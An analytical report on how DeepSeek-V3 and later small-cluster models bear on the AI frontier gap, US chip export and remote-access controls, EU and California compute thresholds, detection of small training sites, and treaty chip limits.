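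In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its tests of DeepSeek's models in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 (a later version of V3) with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

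The announcement had a political purpose, and in it the Commerce Secretary declared that "American AI dominates". But software engineering was also where V3 trailed Claude in DeepSeek's own tests, so the pattern is believable.

### Other models trained on a few thousand chips

At least three later models are useful for judging whether V3 was a one-off, the work of an unusually good team at a lucky moment.

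Moonshot, another Chinese company, trained Kimi K2 on H800s in 2025. Its technical report doesn't give the number of GPUs, but it does give the numbers of tokens and active parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, these imply that pre-training took 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, about a tenth less than V3's. At the training speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, the same cluster could have pre-trained Kimi K2 in seven weeks. In July 2025, Kimi K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

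The French company Mistral AI trained Mistral Large 3 from scratch on 3,000 H200s. The model is almost the same size as V3, with 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. When it came out in December 2025, it ranked second on LMArena among open models that don't reason at length, and sixth among all open models.

The best-documented case is Trinity Large, from the American start-up Arcee AI. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes training it on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips, the same number of GPUs as DeepSeek used. Arcee's technology chief, Lucas Atkins, told VentureBeat that pre-training took 33 days. Arcee began releasing versions of the model on 27 January 2026, according to *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026).

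| Model | Chips | Days of pre-training | Tokens | Active parameters | Standing at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 2,048 H800s | 54 | 14.8 trillion | 37 billion | Close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | H800s, number undisclosed | Undisclosed | 15.5 trillion | 32 billion | First among open models on LMArena, fifth overall |
| Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | 3,000 H200s | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 41 billion | Sixth among open models on LMArena |
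| Trinity Large, January 2026 | 2,048 B300s | 33 | 17 trillion | 13 billion | About level with V3, 13 months later |

The last entry uses test scores that Arcee AI published for the first version, a preview with only light fine-tuning. The preview scored 87.2 on MMLU, 75.2 on MMLU-Pro and 63.3 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 88.5, 75.9 and 59.1 for V3. The two companies may have run the tests differently, so small differences don't matter.

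Training Trinity took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, 40% of V3's computation, but 1.62 million GPU-hours, 61% of V3's. By the rule of thumb, each B300 averaged 227 TFLOP/s, compared with 343 for DeepSeek's H800s, although VentureBeat describes the B300 as roughly twice as fast as the previous generation. Arcee therefore used only about a third as large a share of its GPUs' capacity as DeepSeek did.

New hardware and a sparser design are likely reasons for this. Trinity was among the first large models trained on B300s, and Sirovatka and colleagues report repeated GPU faults. Early versions of PyTorch, the programming framework they used, did not fully support the chip, and some later versions ran more slowly. Trinity is also sparser than V3, with 3% of its parameters active, and the Amazon study described earlier found that sparser models take more GPU time per FLOP.

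Arcee could accept this inefficiency because its hardware made other problems easier. It spread each layer's experts over the eight GPUs of a single server, so tokens didn't have to leave the server to reach an expert. DeepSeek had needed 64 GPUs in eight servers, and much of its hardest software dealt with the resulting traffic. Atkins thought Trinity would have taken two to three months on the older Hopper chips. If he meant the same number of GPUs, that is 3.0 to 4.4 million GPU-hours, more than V3 took, even though Trinity needed less than half as much arithmetic.

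Trinity's reported cost covers more than V3's does. The Decoder puts it at roughly $20 million, about half of all the venture capital Arcee had raised. According to the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, this paid for four models over six months, including salaries and data. The total is below the $27–38 million estimated above for developing V3.

The 33 days don't include preparing the text. The data company DatologyAI used existing models to write over 8 trillion tokens of new training text. About 6.5 trillion of these were rephrased from good web pages, for example by turning an article into questions and answers. Arcee's low training compute therefore depends partly on earlier models and on computation not counted in its GPU-hours.

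Arcee also borrowed heavily from DeepSeek. Trinity uses the same kind of shared and routed experts, the same sigmoid scores and a modified version of the bias method for balancing the load. The first runs of Trinity Large used the original method and had an unstable router. Sirovatka's team suspected the fixed size of the bias changes, which keeps each bias moving back and forth around its ideal value. They made the changes smaller as the load approached balance and averaged them over time. Training then finished without any sudden jumps in the loss.

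Companies in at least two other countries have since trained large models on clusters about the size of V3's. But neither Mistral Large 3 nor Trinity was as close to the leading closed models as V3 had been. Kimi K2 probably comes nearest to repeating V3's result, but Moonshot hasn't said how many GPUs it used.

### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek itself moved to larger runs. In April 2026 it released a preview of V4 in two sizes, Pro and Flash. The training set-up described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) includes the batch sizes and learning rates but not the number of chips or GPU-hours. The table therefore estimates what pre-training would have taken on V3's cluster, using the rule of thumb and V3's speed per GPU. The estimate ignores the extra attention work on long passages.

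| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOPs) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| GPU-hours at V3's speed | 2.7 million | 2.0 million | 7.9 million |
| Days on V3's cluster | 54 | 41 | 160 |

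V4-Pro took about three times as much computation as V3, so training it on V3's cluster would have taken more than five months. That is possible, but slow for a company trying to keep up. DeepSeek probably used more GPUs, since Liang reportedly said it had the equivalent of about 20,000 H100s or H800s by May 2026.

DeepSeek never had to return to a saved copy of the model while training V3, but it reports notable instability in the larger V4 runs. Returning to a saved copy stopped the jumps in the loss only temporarily. The engineers traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. They limited the size of those values. They also had the software choose experts with a slightly older copy of the model's parameters, so that the router and the rest of the model stopped reinforcing each other's errors. This second method slows training by about 20%,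 so the software uses it only for a while after a jump.

DeepSeek also dropped V3's limit of four servers per token and redesigned the way it divides the work among GPUs.

Estimates of how far V4-Pro lagged behind the frontier depend on which tests are used. DeepSeek found that at its highest reasoning setting the model beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. From this it estimated a lag of three to six months. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), CAISI put the lag at about eight months and judged V4-Pro about as capable as GPT-5. CAISI noted that V4 would have looked only about two months behind on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report.

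CAISI combined nine benchmarks with a method from educational testing. It gives each model a capability and each task a difficulty, and fits both to the pattern of successes and failures:

chance of success = sigmoid(capability − difficulty)

CAISI then converted the models' capabilities to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a 460-point gap that makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12 times as high. If V4-Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

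| Test | V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 74% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 46% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (computer security) | 32% | 71% |

The models were close on well-known public tests and far apart on the last three. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported GPQA score, so there is no sign that DeepSeek misreported its results. Much of the difference between the lag estimates must come from the choice of tests. CAISI is part of a government that sees China as a rival, but it finalized its benchmarks before it had the results. Its estimate is probably the better guide to new tasks.

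DeepSeek chose the tests for V3, and nearly all of them were public, so the estimated lag of three to seven months could also be too short.

### Huawei chips and a larger site

DeepSeek's hardware plans have grown far more than its training runs. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in September that DeepSeek meant to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at its planned data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is 78 times the number of chips in V3's cluster, though one Huawei chip is not equivalent to one H800. The chips would use only part of the site's planned power.

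The plan may change. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* says that DeepSeek had not confirmed it and that the site is expected to begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028 at the earliest. Outlook Business says that shortages of parts such as advanced memory could limit Huawei's output of the 950DT to the low hundreds of thousands in 2026. Huawei has other customers too, so filling the order could take more than a year.

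TechNode reports that DeepSeek intends to use these chips to answer users and has no current plans to train on them. The order therefore shows how much hardware a popular model needs after training, and is not evidence that a frontier training run now needs 160,000 chips. V4 ran on Huawei's chips when it came out, and Reuters reported within days that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were asking Huawei about new orders. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September 2026 and said in December that Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for it.

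Other Chinese companies do train on large numbers of domestic chips. Meituan, best known for food delivery, said it had trained a model on 50,000 of them, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center*.

### How fast the compute for a fixed level falls

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that better training methods halved the compute needed for a given level of text prediction about every eight months, equivalent to a 2.8-fold fall each year. The plausible range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months. They based the estimate on more than 200 test results for models from 2012 to 2023.

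Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Its more recent figure for the largest AI sites is a doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. The table shows the result if the older trends in methods and training compute continued after V3.

| | December 2024 | December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to reach V3's level (FLOPs) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.4 × 10²⁴ |
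| Time on V3's cluster | 54 days | 19 days | 7 days |
| Compute in a leading training run, relative to 2024 | 1 | 4–5 | 16–25 |

Newer chips shorten the time further. At the speeds given earlier, a GB300 does the work of about four H800s, so 2,048 GB300s would need less than two days in December 2026.

Trinity is a rough check on the trend. It reached about V3's level 13 months later with 40% of the compute, which implies that the compute required halved every ten months. This rate is within the range that Ho and colleagues estimated, although it excludes the compute used to generate Trinity's training text.

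DeepSeek compared V4-Flash's base model with that of V3.2, which has the same number of parameters as V3. V4-Flash scored higher on 17 of 24 tests, with the largest gains in factual knowledge and long texts. It did worse on MATH and on BigCodeBench, a programming test. Sixteen months after V3, DeepSeek had thus trained a somewhat better base model with about a quarter less compute. If the compute needed had halved every eight months, it would have fallen by three-quarters.

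Part of the reason is that DeepSeek wasn't trying to minimise training compute. It trained V4-Flash, a small model with only about a third as many active parameters per token as V3, on more than twice as much text. This takes more computation in training but makes the model much cheaper to run.

After post-training, V4-Flash is also far more capable than its base scores suggest. DeepSeek reports that with enough reasoning it performs comparably to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tasks, a level V3 could not have approached. By that measure, the compute needed for a fixed level of capability has fallen much faster than by half every eight months. But the 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs cover only pre-training. For V4's post-training, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming and then distilled them into one, which may have taken far more than the 5,000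 GPU-hours of V3's post-training. Longer reasoning also moves some of the compute from training to every answer the model gives.

### Whether a small cluster is still enough

The two trends give a rough idea of how quickly a company with a fixed cluster falls behind. Suppose that everyone has access to the same methods, that these improve 2.8-fold a year, and that the leaders also increase their compute fourfold a year. The leaders then advance by a factor of 4 × 2.8, or about 11, each year. The company with the fixed cluster advances by a factor of 2.8, which the leaders achieve in:

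log 2.8 ÷ log 11 ≈ 0.43 years, or about five months

Every year, the company with the fixed cluster loses another seven months.

DeepSeek increased its compute, but by less than fourfold a year. V4-Pro came 16 months after V3 and used three times as much compute, while fourfold annual growth would have given more than six times. By the same calculation, DeepSeek should have lost about four months over that period. If V3 was three to seven months behind, V4-Pro should have been seven to eleven months behind, and CAISI estimated eight. The close match is probably partly luck, since the starting lag is uncertain and compute isn't the only factor.

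Measured lags for open models in general are mostly shorter. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capabilities index. Another of its pages gives an average of three. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, the same pattern CAISI saw with V4. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated from scores by the testing company Artificial Analysis that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind.

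These estimates track the best open model at the time, however many chips its developer used, so they don't show that a small cluster is still enough to get near the frontier. The strongest open models of late 2026 may use many times V3's training compute. A model trained on a small cluster probably lags the frontier by more than the average.

A company with few chips can reduce its lag in ways that the calculation leaves out. It can train on a stronger model's answers, copy published methods, put more effort into its data, or concentrate on a few abilities, as DeepSeek did with mathematics. V4-Flash is the best recent sign that this can work, because V3's cluster could have pre-trained it in six weeks. But DeepSeek was training a larger model at the same time and had several times as many GPUs for experiments and post-training.

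Around 2,000 modern GPUs are clearly still enough to train a model as good as the leaders of 2024, and good engineers can probably do better. There is much less evidence that a company with only those GPUs could stay within six months of the frontier. Speed matters even with a good design. If Trinity had spent two to three months on older chips, Atkins said, "we're in a completely new generation of models" by the time it was finished.

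## What the case means for export controls and compute thresholds

Governments try to control advanced AI largely through its hardware. The United States restricts chip sales, the EU and California regulate models based on how much computation their training used, and some researchers want treaties that limit how many chips anyone can connect without supervision. DeepSeek-V3 complicates all of these approaches because DeepSeek trained it with so few chips and so little computation.

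### Did the export controls fail?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. Engineers who can't get enough chips learn to use them more efficiently, while American companies lose sales. V3 offers some support for this, since DeepSeek designed the four-server limit and the pipeline around the H800's slow links. DeepSeek then published much of the software, which let other Chinese companies use it.

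The export controls probably caused only a small part of V3's efficiency. The largest saving came from the mixture-of-experts design, which reduces arithmetic on any chip. Teams using unrestricted H100s also have to hide the time spent on communication between servers. High-Flyer's engineers were already working around slow links to save money before chip controls existed. Amodei, who was arguing for tighter controls, also wrote that the controls were not the main reason DeepSeek innovated.

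Defenders of the controls point out that V3 did not test the current rules. In *DeepSeek what the headlines miss*, the policy researchers Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang argue that real restrictions on AI chips began only in October 2023, when the United States banned the H800. Amodei thinks DeepSeek's H800s probably shipped before the ban. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) found no technical evidence that DeepSeek evaded the controls. It could not independently confirm that DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, but it calculated that DeepSeek's methods could achieve the reported efficiency on that hardware.

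Anyone who makes this defence concedes that the 2022 rule failed, because Nvidia could get around it by slowing the links between chips. University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) says that DeepSeek got its hardware through "gaps and lags in export control policy". Those gaps are a reason to write better controls, as RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argues. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't*, also concludes that the breakthrough doesn't invalidate the controls.

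The best evidence that the controls had some effect comes from DeepSeek itself. Zhao and colleagues say policy and regulation kept the cluster to just over 2,000 GPUs, although the network design allowed 16,384. With eight times as many GPUs running at the same speed, DeepSeek could have done about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs of training in the same 54 days, close to what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. We don't know whether DeepSeek would have bought that many, since 16,384 is only the number the switches could support. But Heim and Huang quote Liang Wenfeng as saying that DeepSeek's problem "has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips".

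Heim and Huang also quote Liang on needing four times the computing power, and treat this as a sign of the chip shortage. The quote is weaker evidence, because Liang was describing less efficient training methods and use of data, which meant a Chinese company needed more computation for the same result. V3 suggests that DeepSeek had closed much of that efficiency gap.

The controls may matter more for running models than for training them. Heim and Huang estimate that AI companies use 60–80% of their computing power to run models for users, and they argue that restricting chips affects a whole industry more easily than it stops one training run. DeepSeek's experience fits this argument. Answering requests soon took almost as many chips as training V3 had, and the company's reported order for 160,000 Huawei chips was also for answering requests.

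The Huawei order also supports the critics, since every chip that Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia is a possible sale for Huawei. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that recent breakthroughs had eased concerns about the controls. Ren led a network of over 2,000 companies that aimed to make China more than 70% self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028. Amodei had already addressed this kind of argument, writing that Huawei's chips were much less capable than Nvidia's and that China might not be able to make enough of them.

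Amodei's argument about smuggling has held up less well. He wrote that $1 billion of trade can be hidden but $10 billion is hard to hide, and that a million chips may be physically difficult to smuggle. In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's summary *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reported the firm's estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. At 1.4 to 2.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly 600,000 to 1.1 million chips, worth tens of billions of dollars. The estimate comes from one firm's data, and the summary doesn't explain how SemiAnalysis made it. If even half that many chips reached China, a determined buyer could have found another 2,048.

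### Chips rented abroad

Until November 2026, US export rules let a data centre in Malaysia rent a Chinese company chips that no one could ship to China without a licence. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network did not fall under those rules.

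BIS largely closed this route on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts. It also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies from them.

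Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance. BIS assumes that computing power above this level can train or run models that threaten national security. An H800 scores just under 16,000 points, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. V3's cluster scores about 32 million, so renting one like it abroad would now require a licence. The rule would not have affected V3 itself, because DeepSeek trained it on its own machines.

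A Chinese company could still rent just under 760 H800s and repeat V3's training in about five months. If methods improve at the rate estimated in the previous section, training a model of V3's level on those chips in December 2026 would take less than three weeks. But at the speed DeepSeek achieved, the chips would need nearly 11 years to do 10²⁶ FLOPs. The rental threshold therefore obstructs frontier training but doesn't stop anyone from reaching the level of 2024.

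Companies might try to stay below the threshold by splitting their work among several data centres. BIS counts linked data centres together, which makes this difficult for a single large training run. The many small experiments that precede such a run would be easier to split, because they don't need to exchange data.

US policy has both loosened and tightened. In January 2026, BIS (2026) began considering, case by case, licences to export chips to China if they score under 21,000 and have less than 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The H800, with about 3,350 GB/s, is under both limits, so the change reopened a possible legal route to the kind of chip the United States cut off in 2023. Ten months after the change, the United States restricted renting the same chips abroad. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese companies may respond to the rental rule by training at home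 and serving users from data centres overseas.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

Whether controls like these are worth their cost depends partly on what efficiency does to the gap between companies. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of this. A company invests i dollars, and hardware turns the money into a number of operations. Training methods then turn the operations into performance, p:

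p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here fₕ is the number of operations a dollar buys, and fₐ is how much performance those operations produce. As both improve over time, any fixed level of performance gets cheaper, so more companies can reach it (the access effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Any fixed budget, including the largest, also produces a better model (the performance effect). Companies that spend the most therefore tend to find new capabilities first, even as older ones spread.

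V3 illustrates the access effect, since it came close to GPT-4o's performance seven months after that model's release, on a cluster that many companies could afford. The performance effect is harder to see in a single model, but OpenAI had already released o1-preview when V3 came out, and in 2026 CAISI estimated from its tests that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Heim and Huang argue that the methods that let DeepSeek do so much with 2,000 H800s would do far more on 200,000 newer chips.

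DeepSeek doesn't fit Pilz and colleagues' model perfectly. They distinguish large investors, who push the frontier forward, from secondary companies that don't try to. DeepSeek had a secondary company's budget but was trying to reach the frontier, and it developed some of the best training methods itself. The basic model also assumes that everyone gets new methods equally and uses only models they train themselves. When Pilz and colleagues relax these assumptions, they expect large companies to keep their advances secret, which would widen the gap, and note that publishing a model's parameters lets others skip the cost of training. DeepSeek published its methods and parameters, which helped smaller companies but also gave its methods to American companies.

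Pilz and colleagues also predict that smaller companies will catch up wherever performance has a ceiling. The test results fit this prediction. V3 matched its rivals on MMLU, and V4-Pro came close to GPT-5.5 only on well-known public tests. The access effect can therefore look like parity when models are compared on old tests.

The performance effect also gives a rough way to convert an advantage in chips into time. If the leaders' methods and computing power together improve 11-fold a year, as in the previous section's calculation, a rival with the same methods but only 1/r of the computing power is behind by:

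lag in years = log r ÷ log 11

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates r for the United States and China under two policies. In one, the US government strikes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers. In the other, it strictly enforces controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws existing export licences. Both figures for 2030 depend on how quickly China expands its own chip production.

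| Policy | Compute gap in 2027 | Lag | Compute gap in 2030 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 7× | 10 months | 3× or 5× | 5 or 8 months |
| Strict enforcement | 12× | 12 months | 5× or 17× | 8 or 14 months |

On these figures, strict enforcement adds between two and six months to China's lag. This is a crude estimate, because national totals are divided among many companies and the growth rates may not last. If growth slows, the same difference in chips adds more time to the lag.

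People disagree about whether a lead of a few months matters. Rhodium describes Anthropic and many supporters of controls as believing that AI will soon build its own successors, so a short lead at the right moment could be decisive. They also argue that the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows down too. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and others see self-improvement as a normal step in AI development, and they would rather keep China dependent on American chips. V3 doesn't settle this disagreement, because it shows how cheaply a company can follow the leaders but not what the leaders can do with their advantage.

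### Do compute thresholds catch a model like V3?

The EU and California use training compute to decide which models need the most oversight. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act (2024), regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

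V3 took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, counting attention and context extension. Llama 3.1 405B took ten times as many.

| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold (FLOPs) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| V3's compute as a share of the threshold | 38% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B's compute as a share | 380% | 38% |
| Time V3's cluster would need to reach the threshold | 146 days | 4 years |

V3 is well under both limits. Under the EU threshold, Llama counts as a systemic risk and V3 as an ordinary model, although V3 beat Llama on many of DeepSeek's tests. Both models came out before these EU duties began to apply in August 2025. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for such limits to work well. V3 is a strong example in support of her argument.

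Supporters, including Heim and Koessler in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), reply that a threshold is only a first filter, which picks out models for regulators to examine more closely. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, regulators can check it fairly easily, and the limit spares most small developers any paperwork. Under the EU law, the Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOPs if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, taking into account benchmark results, the number of users and other criteria. It could have considered V3 on that basis, but someone would first have had to notice the model and make the case.

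Changing the number wouldn't solve the problem, because the compute needed to reach a given capability is falling while the compute used to train frontier models is rising. Lawmakers would have to lower the threshold almost threefold every year to keep covering models as good as V3, but raise it four- or fivefold every year to keep covering only the leading models. If the threshold stays fixed, more and more developers have to comply, while models with any given capability gradually drop below it. The EU law lets the Commission change its threshold as methods and hardware improve, and California requires an annual review of its definitions from 2027.

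Pilz and colleagues offer a better defence. If the most dangerous capabilities appear first in the most expensive models, overseeing large developers deals with the worst risks "at least for a time". Governments can use the delay before smaller developers catch up to prepare, for example by having the leading models find and fix security flaws. They warn that this may not work where attack is much easier than defence, as it might be in biotechnology. In V3's case the delay was only three to seven months, which gives a regulator little time to study a new capability and organise a response.

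DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which CAISI considered about as capable as GPT-5, was much closer to the EU threshold. By the rule of thumb, its pre-training took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, or 97% of the limit. This estimate leaves out most of the arithmetic in attention and all of post-training, so the full count was probably over the limit of 10²⁵.

### What R1 adds to the problem

R1 makes counting compute even harder. Turning V3's base model into R1 took about 5% as many GPU-hours as training V3. GPUs perform fewer operations per second while a model is generating answers, so those hours amount to roughly 10²² FLOPs, or 0.3% of V3's total. Yet DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 39.2% for V3.

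The California and EU laws both require adding R1's training compute to V3's. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the EU counts work intended to improve a model before release, including generating training data. The addition hardly changes the total, so no plausible threshold could separate V3 from R1.

R1 also learned to reason at length, so part of its improvement comes from computation done each time it answers, which training-compute thresholds don't count. Someone with more GPUs can let the same model reason longer, or generate many answers and choose the best.

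Once DeepSeek had released V3's parameters, anyone with a few hundred GPUs and enough skill could attempt an improvement like R1. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission says that a company modifying someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The step from V3 to R1 used less than a hundredth of that amount. The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 covered one kind of successor, models distilled from a frontier model, but only if the computing cost more than $5 million, far above R1's $294,000.

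Amodei expected the problem to be temporary. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was new in early 2025, so spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought large gains, and several companies could produce a good reasoning model from a strong base model. Once the leading companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on reinforcement learning, cheaply trained models would no longer keep up. If he is right, compute thresholds that count post-training will again cover the best reasoning models. But training an open model to reason as well as R1 would still be cheap, because R1's performance is a fixed target and the methods are public.

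Applying safety duties to V3 before release makes more sense than waiting for R1, because no one can withdraw the parameters once they are published. This approach requires testing what others could turn the base model into, and a regulator can learn little about that from training compute alone.

### Could anyone find a site of a few megawatts?

Rules about training runs work only if someone can find the runs that developers don't report. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways of doing this, including satellite images, energy monitoring, whistleblowers, inspections and tracking the location of chips. Some of these methods would be nearly useless for finding a cluster as small as V3's, which drew about three megawatts.

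Satellite images work well for monitoring the largest sites. Epoch AI uses them to track construction and to estimate a building's power from its outdoor cooling equipment. A gigawatt campus has rows of large halls and its own electrical substation. V3's machine room could have fitted into a few hundred square metres of an ordinary office building or factory, and its cooling equipment wouldn't have looked unusual on either.

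Heat isn't much more revealing. The thermal cameras on the US Landsat satellites have a resolution of 100 metres. Three megawatts spread over a 100-metre square is 300 watts per square metre, less than a third of midday sunlight. Much of the heat would leave as warm air, which is hard to detect from above, and many factories give off just as much. A sharper thermal image could help an observer who already suspected a particular building, but a search of a whole country would turn up far too many candidates.

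Detection through grid records depends less on a site's size, because even a small customer has a meter. A training cluster uses power day and night and can suddenly drop to a quarter of its load when a fault stops all the servers. A utility could look for that pattern. But China uses over 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, so V3's site would account for about one part in 400,000 of the national load. Outsiders would also need the utility's cooperation, and a government hiding the site could refuse it or alter the records. If a factory has its own generators, its grid records might not show the change at all.

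Other ways of detecting a secret project rely on tracing the chips or hearing from the people involved, and would work equally well if the cluster were spread over several buildings. V3's hardware would have cost about $91 million, and a purchase of that size leaves invoices, bank transfers and customs forms. If the project had been secret, any of the V3 report's 139 technical authors could have told someone about it. Whistleblowing works best where employees have legal protection and someone safe to talk to, and would be much less reliable in a secret state programme with a small, carefully chosen staff.

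Chip tracking is probably the most promising method for small sites. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so an inspector could in principle record each one as it leaves the factory and check later where it is. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips also save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, which inspectors could compare with the owner's declared work. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 2,048 of them for a banned run. The chance that a random inspection of n chips includes at least one of those is:

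1 − (1 − 0.002048)ⁿ

Inspecting about 1,120 chips gives a 90% chance of catching at least one, whatever the size of the building. But this works only if the chips are registered and their owner can't fake the snapshots. If SemiAnalysis is right that 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips reached China, the country already has enough for hundreds of clusters like V3's, and a tracking system introduced now would first have to locate them.

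University of Virginia researchers add that it is hard to infer from a finished model what hardware trained it, so publishing a model doesn't reveal an illegal cluster either. DeepSeek's cluster is well known because DeepSeek wrote about it.

The search also gets harder each year. If training methods have kept improving at the same rate, a team could reach V3's level in December 2026 with about 250 H800s running for 57 days, or with about 60 GB300s, which is less than one rack. People who think only frontier models are dangerous can reply that frontier training still needs enormous sites, which satellites find easily. But for anyone worried about a fixed capability, such as help with designing a biological weapon, looking for buildings will not be enough once a small cluster can train a model that has it.

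### Treaties that count chips

Some treaty proposals deal with this by setting their limits very low. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, published a draft called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOPs and require supervision of those above 10²². Any connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest an even lower limit of eight of the best GPUs of 2024.

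The table compares these with the rental rule and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required owners to report clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. For the executive order, the number of H800s is based on their 8-bit speed.

| Limit | Number of H800s | V3's cluster relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order (reporting) | about 50,000 | 4% |
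| November 2026 rental rule (licence) | about 760 | 2.7 times |
| MIRI's draft treaty (monitoring) | 16 | 128 times |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (monitoring) | 8 | 256 times |

DeepSeek would not have had to report V3's cluster under the 2023 order, even if the cluster had been in the United States. Under MIRI's draft, it would have had to register the cluster, and inspectors would have had to stop the run, which used almost four times the training limit of 10²⁴ FLOPs. The cluster would have reached that limit after about 15 days.

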